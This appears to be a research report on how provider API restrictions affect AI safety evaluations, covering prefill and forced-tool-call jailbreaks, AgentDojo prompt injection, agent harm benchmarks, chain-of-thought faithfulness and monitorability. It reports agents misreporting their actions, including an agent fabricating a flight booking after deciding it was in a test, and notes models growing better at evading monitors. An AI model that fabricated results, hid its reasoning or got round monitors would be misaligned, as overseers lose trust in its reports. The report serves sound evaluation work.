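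Some older models still accept these settings if the tester selects an older API version in the header of each request. On Anthropic's own API, these models are Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Only Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 also accept a prefill, and Anthropic will retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027. Unless something changes, Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, will then be the only Claude model on that API that can run a test requiring both controls. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models for comparative studies when it retires them, and it lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models.

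Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that whether testers can turn reasoning off depends on the model. Claude Fable 5, released in June, and Opus 5.5, released in September, always reason. Opus 5, released in July, lets testers turn reasoning off except at its two highest effort levels. Sonnet 5.5 no longer accepts "disabled" and instead has a setting called "between_tools", which turns off only the reasoning at the start of a response. A tester who used this setting for an agent test could not assume that the model had stopped reasoning altogether.

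OpenAI's reasoning models reject the sampling settings temperature and top_p while reasoning is on, and UK AISI notes that reasoning is on by default from GPT-5.5 onwards. Because of this change, a request that set a temperature and left reasoning unspecified worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.5, as a customer reported on OpenAI's forum in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*. Testers can fix this by setting reasoning effort to "none", which OpenAI still supports on GPT-5.6 but not on GPT-6 Astra. If Astra also rejects temperature while reasoning is on, testers cannot set its temperature.

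Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has open weights but a restrictive API. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists a fixed temperature of 1.0, a fixed top_p of 0.95 and reasoning that is always on. The API returns an error for any other value of a fixed parameter. Because top_p is fixed, a test on this API can miss rare answers that the same weights would produce with a higher top_p. But the API accepts prefills (called Partial Mode), so testers can run prefill tests on K3 that they cannot run on the newest Claude models.

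The sampling settings a tester can change also depend on the host. NVIDIA's *Request response from the model* describes a service that runs K3 at any temperature from 0 to 1. The service also accepts a seed, a number that fixes the random draws so that a tester can repeat them, but it keeps top_p fixed. A tester who runs the weights directly can change every sampling setting, but K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and few testers have the hardware to run it.

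| Model and route | Temperature | Prefill | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under older API versions | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | No | Not at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | No | No |
| GPT-5.6 | Only with reasoning off | Unconfirmed | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably not | Unconfirmed | No |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's API | No, fixed at 1.0 | Yes | No |
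| Kimi K3, NVIDIA's API | 0 to 1 | Unconfirmed | No |

### The prefix check

Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, makes some edited-history tests harder to run. When Claude reasons, the API returns an encrypted record of its reasoning, called a thinking block. The tester's software sends the block back with the next request so that the model can build on its earlier reasoning. The API now rejects the request if the system prompt, the list of tools or any message before the block has changed. On Fable 5.1 this rule applied only to accounts created on or after 31 August, but on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 it applies to every account.

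Suppose a tester has recorded five steps of an agent's work and wants to change a tool's output in step two, keep steps three to five the same, and see what the model does in step six. The thinking blocks from steps three to five will fail the check. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* describes a setting that removes the failing blocks and lets the request through. The model then sees what it did in those steps but not why, so the run differs from the original in the missing reasoning as well as the changed tool output.

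The tester could instead cut the conversation off after the edit and let the model redo steps three to five. All its reasoning would then be valid, but the new steps would differ from the recorded ones partly by chance, so the tester would have to repeat both versions many times to isolate the effect of the edit. A third option is to write the whole history by hand, without thinking blocks. This history should pass the check, which covers only thinking blocks, but it would lack the reasoning that a real one contains.

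Thinking blocks from Fable 5.2 work only in the account that produced them or one linked to it. If a second team tries to replicate a test by replaying a shared transcript from an unlinked account, Anthropic drops the blocks without returning an error. The team would believe it had repeated the test, but the model would be continuing without its earlier reasoning.

### Reasons for the restrictions

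Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking*, which has the same title as the guide, says the company added the prefix check because people were editing conversations to make Claude reveal its encrypted reasoning. They could then use the reasoning to train other models without permission, a practice called distillation. Anthropic accepts that editing a conversation also has legitimate uses. It applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most distillation-related abuse there.

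The reason for removing sampling parameters is less clear. Anthropic says that deprecated parameters in general "no longer apply to current models" and recommends guiding the model through the prompt instead, but this doesn't explain why they stopped applying. Watermarking may be part of the reason. Anthropic puts a hidden statistical mark in text from several of its models and warns that text from Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the mark when a request changes the sampling parameters. Anthropic does not connect this to the removal, so the link is a guess. Moonshot AI lists K3's fixed values without giving a reason.

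These restrictions can also make a model safer. If no customer can prefill Fable 5.2's answers, no customer can attack it that way, and a missing prefill result matters less for judging the risk from that API. The result would still show whether the model keeps refusing beyond the first few words of an answer, which would matter if someone stole the weights or the provider brought prefill back. It would also allow a comparison with open-weight models, which are permanently exposed to the attack.

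### Errors and dropped settings

When an API rejects a setting that a test requires, the tester gets no score but knows why. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a customer who requested a temperature of 0.1 from GPT-5 nano got an error saying that the model supports only the default value of 1. The cell for that test in the model-test matrix stays blank until someone decides how to handle it.

Many tools prevent such errors by design, because most users would rather get an answer. When Inspect drops a setting with a warning, the run still produces a score, but under different conditions, and the warning may not appear with the score in a results table. Inspect drops settings even for Claude models that could still accept them. UK AISI explains that Inspect no longer passes temperature, top_p or top_k to any Anthropic model, because the newest API version rejects them. A tester who tried to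 rerun an old Haiku 4.5 test at temperature 0 would get the default temperature instead, and could mistake any resulting difference in scores for a change in the model.

OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that the gateway silently ignores sampling parameters for Claude Sonnet 5 and that the request still succeeds. If a team used OpenRouter to test ten models at temperature 0, the Sonnet 5 results would look like the others even though the setting had not been applied. OpenRouter also ignored one way of setting reasoning effort on Claude 4.6 and newer models until 22 June 2026 and then began applying it. The same script run before and after that date could have tested the same model at different effort levels.

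Even a developer's own API can accept a setting and do nothing with it. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes an optional header for reasoning between tool calls, which the API accepts on any model but ignores if the model lacks the feature.

Working around a lack of prefill changes a test more than leaving out the temperature setting does. Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) describes how Agno, a framework for building agents, adds a user message to any conversation that would otherwise end with a prefill. The model then treats the tester's opening words as a finished reply and writes a new one. ProAndMax's *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change* presents a wrapper that turns the prefill into a system instruction to begin with those words. The model can decline that instruction, whereas it can't remove a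 real prefill from its answer. In a prefill robustness test, either workaround would probably make the model look safer than a real prefill would.

Testers can avoid some of these problems by checking what a model accepts before testing it. Anthropic has published each model's capabilities through its API since March 2026, and in October it added fields that show whether a tester can turn reasoning off. A harness could read these fields and mark a cell as "feature missing" instead of running an altered test. OpenAI customers asked for something similar for the GPT-5 series in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*. One couldn't find a clear official list of which models accept which settings, and another compiled a table from tests.

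### How good are the substitutes?

Running a test repeatedly is a fairly good substitute for fixing the temperature when the aim is a stable result. Even temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, partly because batching can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. If a model has a 0.24 probability of answering each of 200 prompts dangerously, one run estimates the overall rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, and ten runs reduce this to about 1 point. Ten runs require ten times as many queries, but they also show the tester how much the answers vary, which a single run at temperature 0 would not.

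Repeating a test at the default temperature doesn't show how the model would score at a different one. A partial exception is a one-word answer without reasoning, where the most common answer over many runs is probably what the model would have written at temperature 0. This doesn't work for long answers, because the model may never write the same text twice. If the test was meant to raise the temperature to look for rare behaviour, repeated runs at the default can take far more requests.

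Some testers have relied on temperature to make random choices when they didn't need to. UK AISI warns that raising the temperature makes output more variable but doesn't make equivalent options equally likely. It advises testers to randomise in the dataset or the code instead, for example by shuffling the order of the answers. This works with any model, whatever its sampling settings.

Structured output is a good replacement for prefills that only control format. The tester supplies a schema (a formal description of the permitted output), and the service restricts the model's answer to match it. For example, a multiple-choice test could require a single field containing A, B, C or D. The schema should include an option for declining to answer, or a model that would have refused may be forced to pick a choice. Structured output cannot replace a prefill robustness test, because it constrains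 the form of the answer without putting any of the tester's words into it.

The remaining approach is to run every model under its provider's defaults and report them. This reflects what most customers get and avoids errors and dropped settings. But the defaults differ a lot. Reasoning effort defaults to medium on GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, to high on Claude Opus 4.8 and to the maximum on Kimi K3. A comparison under defaults therefore partly compares how much reasoning each company chose to provide, and the results can shift when a company changes its default. If some models still accept a fixed temperature, testers can run those models both with it and under the defaults. The difference between the two scores gives a rough idea of how much the setting matters for that test, and so how cautiously to read the other models' default scores.

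## Tests that need tool calling or computer control

An agent test scores what a model does as well as what it writes. The tester gives the model control of an email account, a bank account or a desktop and checks what happens there. As designed, these tests need native tool calling, and desktop tests usually also need image input because the model has to see the screen.

### One tool call, step by step

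Suppose a user asks an agent how many appointments there are on 15 May. Along with the question, the harness sends a schema for each tool the model may use. A simplified schema looks like this:

```
{"name": "get_appointments",
 "description": "List the appointments on a given day",
 "parameters": {"day": "string, required"}}
```

The model doesn't run anything itself. If it decides to use the tool, it returns a structured request:

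```
{"name": "get_appointments", "arguments": {"day": "2026-05-15"}}
```

The harness checks that the tool exists and that the arguments fit the schema, then runs the function and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and either requests another tool or answers the user. An agent is a model running in this loop until it finishes the task or reaches a limit.

A setting called tool choice determines whether the model may or must call a tool. Providers encode schemas, requests and settings differently, so UK AISI's *Model APIs* requires the code that connects Inspect to each provider to convert them into the model's format. A bug in that code can look like a mistake by the model.

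### Scoring actions in a simulated world

A safety test adds a simulated environment to this loop, so that the agent can't do real damage, and a scorer that inspects the agent's actions. Reading the agent's own account isn't enough. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that emailed a new employee to say the staff handbook was attached, although its request to the email tool contained no attachment.

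*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests whether agents carry out openly malicious requests. It has 110 base tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and harassment, expanded to 440 by leaving out details or adding a hint about which tool to call first. The tasks use 104 simulated tools. In one task, the user asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and email them an order. The scorer checks whether the agent called the search, web page and email tools in the right sequence and wrote to the right address. A second model judges only whether the email asks for a passport. The harm score is the average share of such checks that an agent passes.

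Of the 15 models in the study, Mistral Large 2 had the highest harm score without any attack, at 82.2%, and refused only 1.1% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85.2% and scored 13.5%, but a standard jailbreak (a prompt written to defeat a model's safety training) raised its score to 68.7%.

Andriushchenko and colleagues had to adapt the test for two model families. They left out about 16% of the tasks for Google's Gemini models, because the API returned an error when a function took no arguments. Meta's Llama 3.1 models often wrote invalid tool calls, so they received an extra prompt explaining the format. The study also used forced tool choice as an attack, which wasn't available for the three Gemini and three Llama models. The results table has dashes in place of these models' scores under the attack, but the main chart repeats their scores from ordinary requests, with a note in the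 caption. A reader who looked only at the bars would wrongly conclude that the attack had no effect on these six models.

In AgentHarm the user is the attacker. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, test prompt injection, where the user is honest and an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They built four simulated environments and paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

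| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel agency | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Ordinary code compares the environment before and after each run to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Against GPT-4o, an injection that addressed the model and the user by their correct names succeeded in 47.7% of cases. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. Nine of the ten models used native tool calling. Llama 3 70B lacked it, so it received a prompt describing the tools.

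Researchers still use both tests. *StepGuard* (2026), a study of software that checks an agent's actions before they happen, ran them alongside AgentDyn, a newer injection test with longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub. AgentDojo has also grown. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes more than 900 pairs, so a recent AgentDojo score may not cover the same cases as one from 2024.

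### Controlling a whole computer

In a computer-control test, the model typically looks at screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes, so the interface has to pass images back to it. By default, Inspect treats a newly added provider as unable to accept images in tool results, unless the developer of the connecting code specifies otherwise.

OS-Harm, one of the best-known tests of this kind, covers deliberate misuse, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model itself. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) instead examine ordinary requests that an agent can complete in an unsafe way, such as by overwriting an unrelated file or giving too many people access to a document. They took 40 tasks from OSWorld, a test of desktop skills, and changed the files and settings on the simulated computer to create 45 versions with a tempting unsafe shortcut. They kept the user's instruction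 the same and always left a safe route. Code checked whether the agent finished the task and whether it left protected files, permissions and settings alone.

The agent completed 62.2% of the tasks safely and 37.8% unsafely. It left none unfinished because Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan used only tasks whose original versions it could already complete. That makes its result easy to interpret, but a weaker agent would leave some tasks unfinished, and a low rate of unsafe completion could simply reflect failure to finish. With the researchers' best guardrail, a second model that reviews each action beforehand, unsafe completions fell to 33.3% and safe completions didn't change. The guardrail stopped two unsafe runs, but the agent didn't go on to finish those tasks safely.

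Testers can replace computer control with ordinary tools, though this makes the test less realistic. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) adapted 18 tasks from BrowserART, a test in which agents operate websites, by writing a tool for each function the agent would otherwise find on a page. A model without image input can then take part, but it no longer has to find the right button or notice a warning on the screen.

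### How interfaces differ now

According to Anthropic's release notes, the newest Claude models (Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) return an error when a request forces them to call a tool, so AgentHarm's forced-call attack can't run on them. In 2024, that attack raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 26.9% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 11.1% to 33.9%. Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that forcing a call can work like a prefill, because the model's answer begins as if it had already agreed.

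Computer-control tools vary by both model and host. Anthropic introduced a new set of tools in 2026, and Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 reject the older tool on Anthropic's own API and on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, the same models use the older one. Inspect chooses the right tool automatically and logs each action in the same form either way, so the record of actions doesn't show which interface the model had. If a tester compares Opus 5.5 on Google Cloud and Bedrock, the interfaces will differ too. According to UK AISI, Anthropic doesn't offer the new tools on Microsoft's Foundry. According to Anthropic's notes on Fable 5.2, that model doesn't accept the older tool outside Bedrock. If both are right, nobody can run a standard computer-control test of Fable 5.2 on Foundry.

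OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna can call tools through the older Chat Completions API only with reasoning off. UK AISI's Inspect avoids this problem by using OpenAI's newer Responses API by default. A team whose harness supports only Chat Completions would have to test Luna as an agent without reasoning, and its score could be quite different from that of the agent most customers use.

| Model and route | Restriction | Consequence for a test |
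|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | No forced tool choice | Forced-call attack can't run |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 on Anthropic's API or Google Cloud | New computer tools only | Older scripts return an error |
| The same three models on Amazon Bedrock | Older computer tool only | Interface differs from other hosts |
| GPT-6 Luna on Chat Completions | Tools only with reasoning off | Test measures a non-reasoning agent |

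A provider's own tools can also affect the result of an injection test. Since October 2026, the web-fetching tool in Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, has opened only addresses that already appeared in certain trusted places, such as the user's message or a search result. Output from most other tools doesn't count as trusted. If a malicious email told the agent to send data to an attacker's website through this tool, the attempt would fail even if the model obeyed. This protects customers, but a tester who wanted to measure the model's own resistance would have to supply a different tool.

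### Tool emulation and what it costs

When a model has no native tool calling, the tester can use tool emulation. The prompt lists the tools and specifies a format for requesting them, and the harness searches the model's text for requests in that format. AgentHarm's prompt for Llama 3.1, for example, tells the model to put the request on one line, with the function's name in an opening tag, then the arguments and a closing tag, and to write nothing else in that message. If the model adds a sentence or splits the request across two lines, a strict parser may miss the call.

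It is hard to establish how much scores change when a model is prompted to call tools instead of using native tool calling. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard compares models' function calls with correct ones, but as Andriushchenko and colleagues described it in 2024, it didn't run the functions or test long sequences of calls. A gap between native and prompted calls on that version therefore wouldn't have shown how errors build up over a task. AgentHarm and AgentDojo do test sequences, but their main results don't compare native and prompted calls for the same model.

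AgentHarm's scores hint that format problems can affect results more than ability does. On harmless tasks, Llama 3.1 405B scored 38.6%, slightly below the 42.7% scored by the 8B version, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. GPT-4o scored 89.9%. It would be odd for the largest Llama model to be the worst at sending emails and searching the web, so trouble with the call format is a plausible explanation, though the study doesn't isolate its effect.

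Emulation may also change refusals. Andriushchenko and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to reason about its function calls before acting. GPT-4o's refusals rose from 48.9% to 61.7%, and its harm score fell from 48.4% to 32.8%. An emulation prompt adds far more text. If testers emulate tools for one model and use native calls for the rest, they can't assume that the difference in harm scores comes from the models.

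Asking for the same help in a chat is a poor substitute for testing a model with tools. When Andriushchenko and colleagues rewrote AgentHarm tasks as chat questions, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 50.0% to 72.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 88.6% to 95.5%. Under the jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 29.5% to 72.7%. One of the four models refused less often in chat under the jailbreak, but a model tested only in chat would generally have looked safer than it was as an agent.

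### When a failed call looks like safe behaviour

Suppose an injected instruction tells a banking agent to send money to an attacker. The model obeys and writes this request:

```
{"name": "send_money", "arguments": {"to": "attacker", "amount": 500}
```

If a prompt injection tricks a model into requesting a money transfer but the model omits the final bracket from its tool call, the test harness can't read the request and no money moves. A scorer that checks only the account balance then records a failed attack, just as it would if the model had noticed the trick and ignored it. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They attribute this partly to weaker models often failing to carry out the attacker's goal even when the injection works.

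A matched harmless task helps to distinguish refusal from inability. AgentHarm has one for every malicious task. The counterpart to ordering a fake passport is finding the UK consulate's website and reporting a lost passport by email, which requires similar searching and writing. A model that fails both tasks probably can't do the work, but one that completes the harmless task and declines the malicious one is refusing. In AgentDojo, testers can similarly give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request to see whether the agent can complete it.

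The following AgentHarm scores, all without an attack, show how much this matters:

| Model | Harm score | Refusals | Score on harmful tasks it didn't refuse | Score on harmless tasks it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 85.2% | 91.0% | 82.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.0% | 70.5% | 45.7% | 44.3% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 7.4% | 75.5% | 29.3% | 39.7% |

The harm score is roughly the share of malicious tasks a model doesn't refuse multiplied by its score on those tasks. By this measure, Gemini 1.0 Pro looks safest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B look equally safe, even though Llama attempted twice as large a share of the tasks as Claude and did them about half as well. If Llama still refused as often as it does now but matched Claude's 91.0% on the tasks it attempted, its harm score would be about 27%. A better tool-call format alone might produce part of that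 increase, without making the model more willing to help.

The score on harmless tasks is an imperfect measure of ability. Claude did better on the malicious tasks it attempted than on the harmless ones, perhaps because the few it didn't refuse were easier. Still, if a model struggles with tools, its harm score is almost impossible to interpret without a matched ability score.

Baek and colleagues handle this problem in the scoring. If a safety check concerns an email's contents and the agent never sent the email, they mark the check "NA" and leave it out of the safety score. They also report how often this happens, because an agent that fails early could get a high score from the few checks that remain. In the worst case, 67 of 350 checks (19.1%) were NA. The agent passed 227 of the other 283, for a safety score of 80.2%. If it had reached every step, its score could have been anywhere from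 65% to 84%, depending on how it did on those 67 checks.

### What the joint testing exercises found

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies since renamed, began with a pilot in late 2024. The US, UK and Singapore tested one model on mathematics and question answering, and recorded their sampling and parsing choices to compare the effects. The network's third exercise tested agents. Seah and colleagues report its results and treat the methods as more important than the scores.

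One part of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The organisers chose two models partly because they had built-in tool calling, so the exercise provides no results for models without it. Even with these two, about 30% of harmless tasks in English failed in execution. The tools caused some of these failures. For instance, a simulated GitHub search didn't support the real site's syntax, which agents kept using.

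Under the scoring rules, an agent's inability to operate its tools could raise or lower its safety score, depending on the task. The agent failed if the task was harmless, but if the task contained an injected instruction, it passed as long as the injection didn't succeed. Annotators could mark a run NA when a technical failure made it impossible to judge, but this lowered the pass rate because the denominator included all tasks.

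The smaller model's pass rate on sensitive-information tasks was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. Canada's analysts found many more failed tool executions in the Farsi runs, where agents often started a harmful task but only partly finished it. They concluded that the model was less able in Farsi, not more cautious, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. The original labels didn't show how often agents used tools successfully, so France's team added a question about failed tool calls to the judging model's instructions.

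The other part of the exercise measured hacking skill in two open-weight models. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) names the EU's AI Office as one of the three members that ran it. Invalid calls weren't a major cause of failure, since more than half the tool calls went wrong in only 6.3% of tasks for one model and 2.8% for the other. But the first model called a tool that didn't exist in 33% of its attempts, compared with 2% for the second. Seah and colleagues class these calls as hallucinations. Most of the first model's calls to nonexistent tools were to one named "unknown", which looks more like a placeholder that software inserts after failing to read a name, so the parser may have caused some of these errors.

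The testers also removed either the Python tool or the shell tool, while leaving the underlying software installed. This had no significant effect on success rates, because the models usually ran Python through the shell or shell commands through Python. But on one set of tasks, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by 13 for one model and 120 for the other. An agent that can call other tools can often work around a missing one, so losing one tool is a much smaller handicap than having no reliable way to call tools at all.

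### Does the Model Context Protocol close the gap?

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A developer writes an MCP server for, say, a calendar, and any agent program that supports the protocol can discover and call its functions. This could save testers a lot of work. Seah and colleagues had to rewrite many tools by hand and ended up with about 1,000 after translation.

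MCP standardises the connection between the agent program and the tool. The program still has to present the tools to the model and read the model's requests, either in each model's native format or by emulation. A standard calendar server doesn't help a model that can't write a valid tool call. The protocol also doesn't restore forced tool choice or let GPT-6 Luna reason while it uses tools on Chat Completions.

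The study by Baek and colleagues gives some idea of how comparable results become when all testers use MCP. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea each built a testing pipeline for the same 12 office, customer-service and personal tasks. Both connected every tool through MCP, used the same three agents, judging model and criteria, and ran every agent ten times per task.

| Agent and tasks | Measure | Singapore's pipeline | Korea's pipeline |
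|---|---|---|---|
| Model B, Singapore's tasks | Runs fully correct and safe | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Model C, Korea's tasks | Correctness checks passed | 89.7% | 74.2% |
| Model C, Korea's tasks | Safety checks marked NA | 2.5% | 19.1% |

The ranking changed too. In Singapore's pipeline, Model B scored highest on correctness for both sets of tasks, but in Korea's pipeline, Model A scored highest on Korea's tasks. MCP didn't necessarily cause any of these differences. Singapore simulated the user as a conversation partner, while Korea made the user a tool that the agent had to call. The two institutes also set different limits on run length, and Singapore excluded eight of Model C's 60 runs on Korea's tasks for exceeding its limit, which probably removed some NA results. The comparison shows that two competent teams can share a protocol, a judge and a set of tasks and still get scores more than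 20 points apart.

MCP is more promising as a substitute for computer control. For a flight-booking task, both institutes gave the agents a browser through an MCP server called Playwright, which presents a page as a list of numbered elements that the agent can click using ordinary tool calls. The task was one of the hardest, and the only one in which agents explicitly recognised that they were in a simulation. When the booking site failed to open, one agent decided it was in a test environment, made up the reservation details and added the flights to the calendar.

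## Tests that need reasoning traces, weights or removable safeguards

The log of an agent test can show that the agent made up a flight booking, but not why. The agent's reasoning trace or activations might explain it. A tester may also want to know what the agent would have done without the provider's filters. Tests that address these questions need the text of the trace, the model's weights, or a way to turn off the safeguards, all of which providers of closed models usually withhold.

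### Raw, summarised and encrypted traces

A raw trace is the text exactly as the model wrote it, and anyone who runs an open-weight reasoning model can read it. A summarised trace is a shorter account of that text. An encrypted trace, such as Claude's thinking blocks, is a string of characters that only the provider can read. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the customer's software is only meant to send this string back to the provider.

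OpenAI's API can return reasoning in this encrypted form, and UK AISI has set Inspect to request it by default. Anthropic omits the reasoning text from Claude Haiku 5.5's responses unless the customer asks for a summary. For some larger models, Anthropic also offers short progress updates that the model writes between tool calls.

A summary may be enough to show roughly how a model approached a task, but it is unreliable for a test that looks for a single remark in a long trace. If the remark is missing, the tester can't tell whether the model never wrote it or the summary left it out. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer doesn't solve this, because the answer is new text written for a reader. The request may also fail, since Anthropic has a refusal category called "reasoning_extraction".

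Sometimes a model produces no reasoning trace. UK AISI notes that GPT-5.6 models may do no reasoning on easy prompts, even at high effort settings.

### How a faithfulness test works

A trace is faithful if it mentions what actually influenced the answer. Testers can't observe every influence, so they plant one and look for it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
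2. Ask again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the answer changed to the hinted option.
4. For influential hints, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of answers influenced by a hint whose reasoning trace acknowledges the hint. Suppose a model first answers C, then switches to B when the prompt says a Stanford professor believes the answer is B. If the trace gives only chemistry arguments for B, the trace is unfaithful.

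Young used six kinds of hint, including the professor's opinion, a claim that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, an answer key in the question's metadata, and an answer obtained through unauthorised access. The study put 498 questions to 12 models in a total of 41,832 runs. The five hints that added text to the prompt changed the answer in 10,276 cases, about a third of the time.

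Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Traces acknowledged the unauthorised answers most often (79.4%) and the supposed earlier conversation least often (35.5%). Model size explained little of the variation, as QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think both have 32 billion parameters but had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

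These figures depend heavily on the judge. Young also scored the traces with a keyword search, using a panel of three models for unclear cases, and got an overall rate of 82.6%. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first under that method and seventh under Sonnet. For the professor hint, the rate was 97.3% under the keyword method and 53.9% under Sonnet. The keyword search accepted any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the trace relied on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor but presents the answer as independently reached would pass the search but could fail with Sonnet.

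Random changes in a model's answers can also lower the score. Suppose a model changes its answer in 6% of repeat runs without any hint, and a third of those changes are to the hinted option. The test would then wrongly count 2% of runs as influenced, and their traces would look unfaithful for not mentioning a hint that had no effect. If hints truly influenced about a third of runs, roughly one in 17 of the runs counted as influenced would be an error. Young set the temperature to 0, which reduces such changes but doesn't rule them out, and ran each question only once without a hint. Running each question several times without a hint would give an estimate of the error.

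### Which models these studies can include

Young describes all 12 models as open-weight, but the size of Seed-1.6-Flash is undisclosed, which would be odd for a model anyone could download. Young accessed every model through OpenRouter, so the study needed readable traces but not the weights. The 12 include no closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The only OpenAI model tested was the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, and there is no good reason to assume that GPT-6 Astra would score the same.

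Earlier studies covered between two and four models each. In the best known, Chen and colleagues found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The 25% rate for Claude therefore doesn't show that it is less faithful than all 12 models Young tested.

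When a provider hides the reasoning trace, testers can instead check whether the answer mentions the hint. Young compared traces and answers using a keyword search, which is cruder than the Sonnet judge but applies the same criterion to both. On average, about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of answers.

| Model | Trace acknowledges hint (Sonnet) | Trace mentions hint (keywords) | Answer mentions hint (keywords) |
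|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

Reading answers instead of traces changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Seed-1.6-Flash has the least faithful traces in the study, but its answers mention the hint more often than those of DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, whose traces are the most faithful. Young suggests that models suppress acknowledgement of the hint in their answers. That may be too strong, because the prompt required them to select exactly one option, and a short answer leaves little room for explanation. Either way, a tester who read only the answers would learn very little about the traces.

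### Traces are becoming less informative

A trace can be useful even if it isn't fully faithful. Companies increasingly use monitors, usually other AI models, to watch what agents do and stop them before they cause harm. A monitor that reads the trace needs only enough of the agent's reasoning to detect a harmful plan.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two abilities that make monitoring reasoning traces harder. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which improves as models get better at predicting text in their initial training and with some changes to their architecture. The second is controlling what the trace contains, which can increase with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and with training on text that other models wrote. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but expects more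 intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trend in government tests of unreleased models, run by UK AISI. Many of the properties that monitoring depends on were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Recent models have also become better at getting past some monitors in simulations, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

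Outsiders would struggle to check these findings on the newest closed models. A tester has to turn reasoning off to measure what a model can do without it, but GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 always reason. The tester also needs access to the trace to measure how well a model controls it. Customers who rely on monitors therefore have to trust a developer or a government institute to tell them whether the traces are still worth monitoring.

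### What testers can do with the weights

Testers who have a model's weights can compute gradients, read and change activations, and fine-tune the model, so they don't have to rely on what it writes.

Gradients make the search for a model's weak points much faster because they can show the effect of small changes to the input. Suppose a tester wants to find the single-token replacement in a 20-token passage that would most increase the chance of a harmful answer, and the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Trying every replacement would take about 640,000 requests. One gradient calculation approximately ranks them all, so the tester needs to try only the most promising.

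Activations let a tester look for signs of a behaviour inside the model. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier such as

score = w · a + b

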